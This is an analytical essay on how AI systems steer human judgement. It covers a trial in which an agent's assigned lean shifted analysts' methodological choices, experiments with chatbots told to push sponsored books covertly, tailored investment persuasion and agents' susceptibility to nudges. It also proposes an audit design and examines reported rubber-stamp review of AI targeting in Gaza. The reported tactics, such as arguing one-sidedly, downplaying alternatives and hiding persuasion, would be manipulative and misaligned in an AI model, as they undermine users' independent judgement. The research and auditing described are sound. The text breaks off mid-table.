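The researchers made the leans strong to measure their effect. An agent in ordinary use may push less, particularly when the analyst has firm views or the task is clearly specified. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) suggests that framing distorts agents' own analytical choices less when the user states which effect to estimate and which variables to leave out. But an agent with no assigned lean still favored some options. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran theirs that way, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. That agent would push every team using it the same way, whereas the leans in the trial, set by coin flips, pushed different analysts in different directions.

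The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun, so early results could in principle have influenced it. This matters little for the main finding. Even if those 17 people had followed every lean, the other 33 would have had to follow about 79% of theirs to produce the 86% average, and that corresponds to a flip effect of 58 points among the 33. The timing matters more for the recommendation, where a small change in the analysis moves the p-value across the usual significance threshold.

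The study also used only one task, with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience in analysis. Specialists working in their own field might have started with more views of their own.

The trial had no randomised group without AI, so nobody can say what the 50 analysts would have chosen on their own, or how much of the 72 points came from each direction of the lean. *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, compares the 50 with 11 other analysts who chose to work without the agent. The median time was 90 minutes for the 11 and 65 for the 50, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. However, the 11 were less experienced on average, so the agent may not explain these differences.

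### Whether following a good argument is a loss of judgement

TecnoAndroid objects that people who follow a convincing and methodologically sound argument do not give up their intellectual autonomy. This is right for a single analyst, since the agent argued honestly and both options were defensible.

The objection is weaker when applied to the group. The coin flip gave both sets of analysts, on average, the same mix of skills and opinions. If they had weighed one option against the other, roughly the same share should have chosen yield per hectare whichever way the agent leaned. Instead, most chose the option the agent argued for. An analyst can follow a sound argument for one option without weighing it against the other. The researchers attribute the agent's influence to its "making the case for only one option". It seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and in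 39% of decisions the participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The trial does not show whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. *Как ИИ без давления способен менять мнение человека* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Ведомости (Vedomosti), reports an experiment on moral dilemmas that suggests persuasion. People who agreed aloud with a group often wrote down a different answer in private, but people who agreed with an AI did not. Even if the analysts were persuaded, the organisation has a problem, because it treats an analyst's signature as evidence of an independent judgement. If ten teams use the same agent and reach the same conclusion, a board may think it has ten independent opinions when it has little more than one.

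### An audit an organisation could run

The hospital group could adapt the trial to its planning software in five steps.

1. Collect past cases that are already closed, each with two plans that specialists outside the vendor consider defensible. Label the plan that the software normally favours Y, and the other X.
2. Prepare three versions of each screen. One leans toward X, one leans toward Y with the same strength, and a neutral one makes the best case for both. The leaning versions should use the order, badges and wording of the real product, since exaggerated ones would measure a different system.
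3. Write down the analysis, and the flip effect that would lead the group to change the software, before anyone takes part.
4. Assign the versions at random, so that each manager sees every version equally often.
5. Record the choice, the time taken, any change of mind, the written reasons and everything that appeared on the screen.

If the software adapts to its user, the auditor should fix only the direction of the lean and let the software vary its wording and timing as usual. The auditor can then compare the managers' final choices to measure the effect of the whole sequence of prompts.

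The audit withholds information from the people taking part, so it needs safeguards. Using closed cases ensures that no patient is harmed, and every version must state only true facts. The managers should agree beforehand to an exercise that varies the presentation in ways explained to them only afterwards, which is close to what Yeung calls second-order consent. They should be able to withdraw, and to see their own results at the end. Their superiors should see only the group's results, so that the exercise does not become a staff appraisal. Someone independent of both the vendor and the project should approve the plan. Advance notice may make managers more watchful than usual, in which case the audit will understate the effect.

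The number of managers depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions *p* and *q*, with a two-tailed test at the 5% level, the number of decisions needed under each lean is about

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. To detect a flip effect of 20 points, say 60% against 40%, *n* is 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95, which makes 190 decisions in all. The same formula shows why the trial left the final recommendation uncertain. Detecting 54% against 36% takes about 116 people under each lean, or 232 in total, and the trial had 50.

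Several decisions by one manager carry less information than the same number by different managers. If each manager makes *m* decisions, and the correlation between a manager following one lean and following another is *r*, the total number of decisions has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With four leaning cases per manager and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so the group needs 304 decisions, or 76 managers.

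Suppose it recruits 80, and each judges two cases with a lean toward X, two with a lean toward Y and two neutral ones. That gives 160 decisions of each kind, with these invented results:

| Version of the screen | Chose X | Chose Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leans toward X | 116 (72.5%) | 44 (27.5%) |
| Neutral | 104 (65%) | 56 (35%) |
| Leans toward Y | 60 (37.5%) | 100 (62.5%) |

The flip effect is 72.5 − 37.5 = 35 points. The managers followed the lean in 116 + 100 = 216 of 320 decisions, or 67.5%, and 2 × 0.675 − 1 also gives 35 points. The 95% confidence interval, adjusted for the repeated decisions, is about 22 to 48 points. The managers still largely made the choices themselves, but roughly one in three decisions depended on which way the software leaned.

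Comparison with the neutral version, which the Anthropic trial lacked, shows that the lean toward Y had the larger effect. The lean toward X added only 7.5 points to X's share, because most managers already preferred X, and that difference could easily be chance. The lean toward Y took 27.5 points away from X. Since the product normally favours Y, in daily use it would be raising the share of managers who choose Y from 35% to 62.5%.

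## How strongly AI systems steer choices, and where the effect is weak

An AI agent's lean changed the analysts' choices in the Anthropic trial by 72 percentage points, while decoy bottles changed British wine purchases by roughly 1%. Results can differ this much because steering ranges from listing an option first to arguing for it through a long conversation. Several 2026 experiments vary one of these factors while holding others fixed, which helps explain where the large effects come from.

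### Placement and active persuasion

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, and told them they would receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so without steering, people would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

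Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The detection score in the table is the average share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
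| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement had very little effect. The search page's result did not differ significantly from chance, and the chatbot's neutral list was not significantly better than the search page. The instruction to persuade added 34 points. All five models had similar effects.

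Each of the chatbot's catalogue searches returned five books, one of them sponsored. When the chatbot tried to persuade, the sponsored book got 61.2% of the choices and the other four shared 38.8%, an average of 9.7% each. A book's chance of being chosen was therefore 51.5 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted it than when the chatbot promoted another book on the list. This flip effect is close to the 53 points in the experiment with dominated funds. For placement alone, the flip effect is 8.5 points.

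The transcripts suggest how the chatbots steered readers toward sponsored books. They wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about the others, and tied it more often to what the reader had said about herself. They also attached caveats to the unsponsored books or described them flatly, but rarely made outright false claims. Readers were especially likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the alternatives. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, but it is a reason for auditors to read what a system writes about the options it isn't promoting.

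Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade reported any bias, although those who did usually identified the promoted books correctly. Instructing the chatbot to hide its persuasion lowered that share to 14.6%, but also made the chatbot a third less successful at persuading people.

Salvi and colleagues also let people swap their book for $1, then told them which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 points among those whom the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. Nobody could switch to a different book, so the result doesn't show how many would have done so.

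Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots created genuine conviction, since people kept the books they had been persuaded to choose about as often as those they had chosen without persuasion. But only 30% to 39% kept their book before learning about the sponsorship. Most preferred a dollar, although the books cost $7.40 on average, which suggests that they didn't care very much which book they picked. Such a choice is probably easier to sway than a hospital manager's.

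### Arguments fitted to the person

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and any order was defensible. The software assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance, regardless of what the participant thought, and the AI argued for it as its own judgement.

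The AI tailored its arguments to the age, job, income, household and values of half the participants. For example, it might tell someone who valued security that she would rather own something that lasts. Separately, it matched its speaking style to the personality of half the participants. The facts and the order of the arguments were the same for everyone.

Tailored arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Matching the AI's manner made a smaller difference (40.8% against 53.3%), which was not statistically significant after Rahman and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

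Fitted arguments led people to change their rankings more, but only part of the extra change was toward the AI's ranking. Rahman and colleagues measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company moved, so swapping two neighbours counts as 2. With fitted arguments, people's average change grew by 0.70, from 1.02 to 1.72, while their movement toward the AI's ranking grew by 0.50, from 0.98 to 1.48. Fitted arguments had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to invest in the company the AI ranked first compared with the one it ranked last.

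Participants given fitted arguments rated the AI much the same as the others did for quality, correctness, intelligence, likeability, two kinds of trust, and willingness to use it again, so a company that monitored only user satisfaction would have missed the effect on their rankings. These participants did feel more influenced (5.20 versus 4.46 on a seven-point scale), but they changed their rankings anyway.

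Good advisers also fit their arguments to a client's circumstances. A person's income and age are real reasons for choosing one investment over another, which may be why personalisation worked here when, as Rahman and colleagues note, it had added nothing in earlier experiments with political messages. But this AI tailored only its arguments to the client, not its recommendation, and could use the same person's income and age to support any of the six rankings.

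### Advice with and without reasons

People might accept an AI's answer because they trust the machine, or because it gives them reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. The researchers, from a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone, and a second group answered on a video call with six actors posing as participants. The other two groups heard a recorded robotic voice that they believed was an AI. One of these groups heard only answers, while the other also heard a sentence or two of justification, for instance that one option preserved more lives. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the recordings gave answers contradicting ordinary moral opinion.

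Venerina and colleagues scored conformity on a scale where lower numbers mean more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. Adding reasons increased conformity by 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for such a short explanation.

The AI with reasons was not significantly less influential than the human majority, but each group had only about 40 people, so this is far from showing that the two were equally influential. The standard error implies a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 for the true difference, and the top of that range is larger than the measured effect of adding reasons.

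In the group with actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from participants' private written answers, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard an AI give reasons. People have little reason to pretend to agree with a machine, so their agreement may last longer, although Venerina and colleagues did not retest participants.

### Warnings and labels

If steering works because people don't notice it, telling them about it should weaken the effect. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study in *Science Advances*. People wrote about contested public questions with an assistant whose suggested continuations favoured one side. The writers' opinions shifted toward that side, while a control group's did not, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Most of the writers called the assistant reasonable and balanced,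 and most denied that it had influenced them.

In a second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift.

A writer who is warned that an assistant is biased can't easily work out how much to correct her own view, because the warning doesn't show how far that view has moved. By then she has also typed out the argument herself and may regard it as her own. The fund investors had a similar difficulty with the bank's disclosure.

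The labels in the book experiment were more specific because they marked the books the chatbot was promoting. With the labels, people chose sponsored books 5.7 points less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Based on the standard errors, the true effect could range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The labels may have helped somewhat, but most of the chatbot's persuasive effect remained. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a label tells people a book is sponsored without showing them that the chatbot's arguments are part of the promotion.

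These results concern people's opinions and the choice of a cheap product. Neither experiment tested a precise warning, such as "this ranking includes a £300,000 bonus for the vendor's own service", which would give a professional a figure to subtract.

### Saying "I don't know"

Advice can also make people decide when they should have held back. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice could not count as sensibly relying on an accurate tool.

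In the second experiment, people without access to the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people with access declined 3%. In a later experiment, when no money was at stake, confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 averaged 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it. Across the experiments without payment, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they would have got right alone.

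Money helped a little. In one experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, with a reminder at every question:

| | Declined | Correct | Wrong | Average result per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 41% | 27% | 32% | −0.5 cents |
| With AI | 8% | 16% | 76% | −6 cents |

The last two columns follow from the others. Anyone could have avoided a loss by declining every question, but people with the AI seldom declined any. Without the payments, they had declined even fewer, 2%, and answered 11% correctly. The results were similar when the software displayed the AI's answer automatically.

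The hospital manager's equivalent of "I don't know" is to reject all three plans and ask for others. A confident recommendation could make the manager less likely to do this, even if the software has a button for it. It is unclear how far this applies to software that is usually right, because Marcoccia and colleagues did not test reliable advice, and people have less reason to withhold judgment when advice is reliable.

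### How weak ordinary nudges are

Claims about the power of nudging have a poor record. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies with about two million participants and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If half of all people would choose an option without a nudge, an effect of this size would raise the share to about 67%.

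However, journals publish successful experiments more readily than failures, so a pool of published studies exaggerates the average effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and estimated an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which would raise the 50% to less than 52%. They could not rule out zero. They also found that effects varied a good deal, so some nudges may work well even if the typical one does not. Automatic enrolment in a pension, for example, has much larger effects than most.

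In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) analysed all 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. The trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the behaviour they encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. The nudges also differed, since government units can often only reword a letter or an email.

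The table puts these results beside those for AI systems:

| Form of steering | What the number measures | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Government nudges | Increase over no nudge | 1.4 |
| Nudges in academic journals | Increase over no nudge | 8.7 |
| Chatbot lists sponsored books first | Flip effect | 8.5 |
| AI fits its arguments to the investor | Extra share of people changing a ranking | 24 |
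| Chatbot persuades but hides it | Flip effect | 26 |
| Chatbot persuades readers openly | Flip effect | 51.5 |
| Chatbot promotes a fund | Flip effect | 53 |
| AI agent argues for a method to analysts | Flip effect | 72 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because a flip effect includes the push in both directions. With two options, it can be twice the effect of adding a nudge to a neutral screen. Even when halved, the fund and analyst results are many times larger than the government average.

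Publication bias probably doesn't explain the book result, because Salvi and colleagues registered their plan in advance, assigned about 400 people to each condition and reported several predictions that failed. But the result may still overstate the effect elsewhere. Researchers paid the participants in all these AI experiments for their attention, whereas government letters have to compete with the rest of the post.

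### Whether adaptation adds power

The 2026 experiments support part of Yeung's claim that hypernudges are extremely powerful. An AI that argues for one option can have a very large effect on people who hold no firm view, and most of them won't notice. None of the experiments shows that the effect comes from the continuous feedback loop, which is the feature Yeung emphasised.

The experiments differed in how much adaptation they allowed. The film experiments mostly used stored answers, and the moral dilemmas used recordings. The book chatbots could adjust to what a reader had just said, but only within one shopping session. Rahman's AI used a questionnaire participants had filled in beforehand, and spoke to each of them once. By Mills's definition, this is closer to a personalised nudge than to a hypernudge. None of these experiments compared a system that learns which presentation works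 on a person with an otherwise identical system that doesn't.

Longer studies are rare. MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a month-long study in which people used an AI to help judge news items. Direct answers were more likely to make people rely on the AI. Guiding questions slowed people down but were associated with better judgement later, when they worked alone. The study shows that a style of advice can affect people's skills over time, which a single session can't capture. It did not test steering people toward an outcome that somebody else wanted.

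The best field evidence on an adaptive system comes from the health recommender NudgeRank. Its developers reported that people opened 13.1% of its messages, compared with 4% for earlier systems, and that daily steps rose by 6.17%. Learning from behaviour apparently helped a lot in getting people to open messages, but much less in getting them to walk. Because this is a single system with a benign aim, and its users can freely ignore its messages, it can't show how strongly a vendor's software could steer a manager who has to use it every day. But the results don't support the claim that adaptation makes steering irresistible.

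The experiments suggest that three conditions matter more than whether the system learns. Steering is strong when the person has no firm view, when the system argues for an option instead of just rearranging the options, and when nobody argues for the alternatives. It is weak when the system relies only on position, or on a message that competes for attention. All three conditions for strong steering can easily hold for a professional using decision support, even if the system doesn't learn.

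### How often problems appear in ordinary use

In experiments, researchers tell a system to push users towards a choice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined conversations in which nobody had told the system to do so. The study used an AI classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025 for signs that the exchange could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, a user might ask whether a partner's behaviour is wrong and accept the AI's verdict as final.

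Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Users tended to rate the problematic conversations more favourably than others, which fits the finding that satisfied people may still have been steered.

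A rate of 1 in 1,300 is low for any one user, but it means about 770 cases in every million conversations, which adds up across a popular product. The figures also count conversations with the potential to distort a person's judgement rather than measuring a flip effect, and they mostly can't show what the person would have thought otherwise. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time would also tend to miss the influence in the Anthropic trial, because a single transcript contains no sign that the agent would have argued just as well for the other method. The low rates therefore suggest that flagrant cases are rare, but they are little evidence of how common subtle ones are.

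### Handing the choice to an AI agent

An AI agent choosing for someone doesn't get tired and can read all 40 hospital plans, but it also responds to nudges, often more strongly than people do. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep (2026) adapted a game in which the player picks one of several baskets containing hidden prizes. The player loses points for looking at the contents, so a good player looks at just enough to make a sensible choice.

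*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) gives the main results for 14 models. When the game offered one basket as a default, people took it about 88% of the time, and several models took it 99% to 100% of the time. When the game made some unhelpful information cheaper to look at, 57% of people used it, compared with 83% to 100% for most of the models. People followed random suggestions 35% of the time early in the game and 25% of the time late in the game. Many models accepted far more of the early suggestions than people did, but some accepted only 7% to 13% of the late ones. The models were responding to the timing of a suggestion as well as, or instead of, its value.

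Agents can do well by following a nudge if the nudge is good. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that random play would earn 150 points and perfect play about 184. Without a default, the small model GPT-4o Mini earned 143, worse than chance, because it used up so many points gathering information. With a default, which was usually a good basket, it earned 180. The agent improved by accepting what it was offered, which someone who checked only the final score could mistake for excellent play. The same behaviour would have benefited a vendor if the default had been set to serve the vendor's interests.

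More computation helps only partly. Cherep found that some newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came close to human sensitivity, but inconsistently. According to Dolan, the researchers put the cost of these models at 30 to 100 times that of a standard model. The researchers also caution that the game is artificial and that effects may differ on real web pages.

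In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested 3,600 agents, built on six recent models, in a more realistic setting, a simulated grocery shop. Each agent bought one product from each of six categories. Some saw a preselected product, others saw a message about what other shoppers did, and a control group saw neither. Both nudges influenced the agents' choices. More reasoning made agents less sensitive to the default, mainly in the providers' flagship models, and more sensitive to the social message, mainly in their smaller ones. A plausible explanation for the second effect is that other people's choices look like evidence, so an agent that looks harder for reasons gives them more weight.

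A person supervising the agent may not see what influenced it. Frey and Ethayarajh use the term "mecha-nudge" for a change in presentation that influences AI agents without making the page materially worse for human readers. If the hospital's manager let an agent choose the ward plan, a vendor could reword its descriptions to influence the agent, and she could read them without noticing anything odd.

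Agents are easier to audit than the manager in one respect, because an agent can restart with no memory of its last run. The hospital could give the agent the same 40 plans a hundred times, reverse the software's lean in half of the runs, and measure the flip effect for that one decision before anyone moves a patient.

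## Checking time, workload and blame in military targeting

An organisation can make a reviewer's choice nominal without changing anything on the screen. It can set how many cases the reviewer must clear and who answers for mistakes so that refusing is allowed but rarely practical. Military targeting is the best-known example, although the military concerned disputes much of the account.

A targeting decision support system combines material such as images, phone records and intelligence files, and suggests whom or what to attack. An officer can accept, revise or reject the suggestion. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once somebody switches it on. The debate about human control has mostly concerned autonomous weapons. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that decision support needs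 the same scrutiny, because the person who formally decides may have no real chance to judge.

### The reports from Gaza

Israel's military was using such systems before the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, said in an interview that one of them had produced 100 new targets a day during the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, whereas the military had at times produced 50 in a year. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes the interview and cites a member of the targeting division who compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged the staff by how many targets they generated.

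A team that produces 50 targets a year has about a week for each. If the same team had to approve 100 in an eight-hour day, it would have just under five minutes per target. The division had hundreds of staff, so this calculation doesn't estimate how long its reviews took. But the time per case shrinks whenever software finds cases faster than the organisation adds reviewers.

The most serious allegations concern Lavender, software that reportedly gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the software marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said that after a manual check of several hundred cases found it right about 90% of the time, the army let officers act on its output without looking at the underlying intelligence.

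One officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks, and said he added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The likely harm to civilians was still supposed to be examined afterward.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a reply to the Guardian, they said the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom officers may attack. They denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and said that directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

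RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an article from a British defence think tank, notes that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say the reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

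The officers' accounts also don't fully agree. The magazine dates the sweeping approval to about two weeks into the war, but one officer said mass strikes on junior militants took place only in the first week or two. But a directive that requires an independent examination doesn't show that anyone had time to make one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

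### What a reviewer can check in 20 seconds

Suppose that B.'s description is accurate. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 83 words in 20 seconds. That is long enough to hear whether a voice on a recording is male, but hardly enough to find out whether a phone has changed hands, whether two residents share a name, or whether a man who talks to militants is a police officer or a relative. According to the officers, Lavender made these kinds of errors.

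B. said that most of the mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The check would miss all of these, because the new user was also male. Even if 20 of 100 errors among 1,000 marked people were women, and the check removed them all, 80 of the remaining 980 targets would still be wrong, or about 8%. B.'s approval also depended on almost nothing about the individual, so if the software had marked a man's male neighbour instead, the same check would have approved the neighbour.

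The 10% error rate is also uncertain. It came from one sample, and B. said that on days with too few targets the staff lowered the score needed for a strike. That would add people who looked less like militants and probably raise the error rate above the one in the sample.

B.'s figures suggest that lack of time was not the main constraint. Sixty reviews of 20 seconds take 20 minutes. At five minutes each, they would take five hours, which is feasible in a day unless he had many other duties. By his account, the reviews were short because the army didn't require longer ones and wanted more targets.

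### Time scarce by nature and time scarce by order

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish this situation from nuclear early warning, where a missile's flight time, typically less than 30 minutes, sets a physical limit on how long leaders have to decide. Supporters of AI hope that it will recognise a launch sooner and give leaders more time. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this, because somebody would have to check the alarm before acting on it, and the check could use up the time saved. If software cut the analysis of sensor data from six minutes to one, but confirming its result took an extra seven, leaders would have two minutes less than before.

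They give three reasons why the check is necessary and slow. A good average record does not establish whether a particular alarm is real. Machine-learning systems can make errors that no person would make, and their workings are often too opaque to explain quickly.

The problem with average records is worst when the event is rare. Suppose the probability of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and the software detects every attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. In a million days it would raise about one real alarm and ten false ones, so an alarm would have about a 9% chance of being real.

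This argument shows only that AI may fail to save time. A separate radar could test the alarm while leaders deliberate, and older warning systems need checking too.

In Gaza, if the officers are right, commanders created the time pressure on reviewers. Amoroso and colleagues point to superiors who expected reviewers to keep pace with the software and rewarded high numbers of approved targets. The officers also said that the army had previously struck family homes only to target senior commanders, but after 7 October designated every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target. The list grew from a few dozen names, each investigated at length, to tens of thousands. The hospital manager's 5 p.m. deadline also created time pressure, on a smaller scale.

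One officer defended the practice by saying that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant, so one accepts the software's margin of error. He has a point, since there are only so many analysts and targets move. But unlike a time limit set by a missile's speed, this shortage of time depended on how many people the army chose to attack, and it could have chosen fewer.

Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice violates the duty to take precautions in attack. They add that an army that knows of a 10% error rate accepts that it is virtually certain to strike people it may not lawfully strike. The IDF maintain that they assess each target individually and that their procedures follow international law.

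### Who takes the blame

A reviewer with plenty of time may still prefer not to reject the software's recommendation. Amoroso and colleagues, quoting a 2014 essay by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, point out that someone who overrides the software takes the blame personally if the override goes wrong, but can blame the software after accepting a bad recommendation.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability, in the reviewer's own judgement, that a recommendation is wrong. Let *R* be the blame she would get for refusing a sound recommendation, and *A* the blame for approving a bad one. If she wants only to avoid blame, she refuses when

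p × A > (1 − p) × R, or equivalently p > R / (R + A)

If she would be blamed equally for either mistake, she refuses whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If she would be blamed nine times as much for a mistaken refusal as for a mistaken approval, she refuses only when *p* is above 90%. She would then approve a strike on a man she thought was 80% likely to be a civilian. Most people would want the threshold to be far below 50%, because the army can often correct a mistaken refusal later but can't undo a strike.

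Rank and presentation both make approval more likely. Subordinates tend to copy superiors who approve readily, and the software shows the reviewer a name but leaves her to search for evidence against it.

### Cadets and swapped choices

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested whether military training makes people better or worse at resisting a machine's mistakes. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Each round lasted seven or ten seconds. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

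| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to it, as a share of easier rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets showed less than half as much automation bias as the public. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still in testing. This description made little difference to how often the public changed their answers.

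The public scored about as well in practice as they would have by guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjusted figures account for practice scores, but they can't separate the effect of military training from the cadets' other differences, or from three years in which AI became far more familiar. Both rates also understate the influence of bad advice, because anyone whose first answer was already wrong had no correct answer to switch from.

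Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and they interpret this as distrust of algorithms. But they count advice as followed only if the person changed their answer, so the figure seems to include rounds in which the person was right from the start.

The cadets had no quota and no commander demanding more approvals, so the experiment tests individuals, whereas the allegations about Lavender concern an organisation. Kahn and colleagues recognise this difference, writing that if procedures call for staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders and not with the operator's automation bias.

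Even a recorded approval may not match what the officer chose. *Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that somebody has swapped one's chosen option for another. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, demonstrated it with photographs of faces. *Choice Blindness in a Military Setting* (2026) took up the effect in applied military work, where the swapped option could be a target or a plan. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that civilians who had compared two unfamiliar texts missed 91% of secret swaps of their preference.

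Some of these people may have noticed and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that participants' pupils widened when they saw a swapped choice, whether or not they mentioned it. People may therefore know their own choices better than their silence suggests, but an officer who senses that the file names a different man does not stop the strike if they say nothing.

### The case for the software

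The best evidence in favour of these systems concerns speed and staffing. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data, to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. These savings could leave people more time for difficult cases, provided that commanders don't use them to pursue more targets.

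Software may also be steadier than people. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. People can also die when operators reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected their combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

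The evidence for greater precision is thinner. In November 2023 the Israeli military said that the Gospel, a related system that recommends buildings to attack, allowed strikes with minimal damage to non-combatants, but this was an assertion rather than a measurement. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. According to the RUSI article, AI could improve targeting, but Israel's use of it was more about speed than accuracy.

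A fair test would give the same cases to the software and to analysts working without it, and compare their errors. Without this comparison, nobody can say whether a 10% error rate is better or worse than the rate it replaced. The number of strikes also matters, because software that halves the error rate but leads to ten times as many strikes causes five times as many mistakes.

### Signs that approval is a formality

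An auditor can look for evidence of merely formal approval without knowing what any reviewer was thinking. The time spent on each case is the easiest thing to measure. The auditor should compare it with how long a competent person needs to open the evidence and make the required checks, and see whether it rises when the evidence conflicts. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on every file, whether or not the evidence conflicts, is probably not reading the files. Long times prove less, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

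The refusal rate is harder to interpret. Consider two invented units that each review 1,000 recommendations:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
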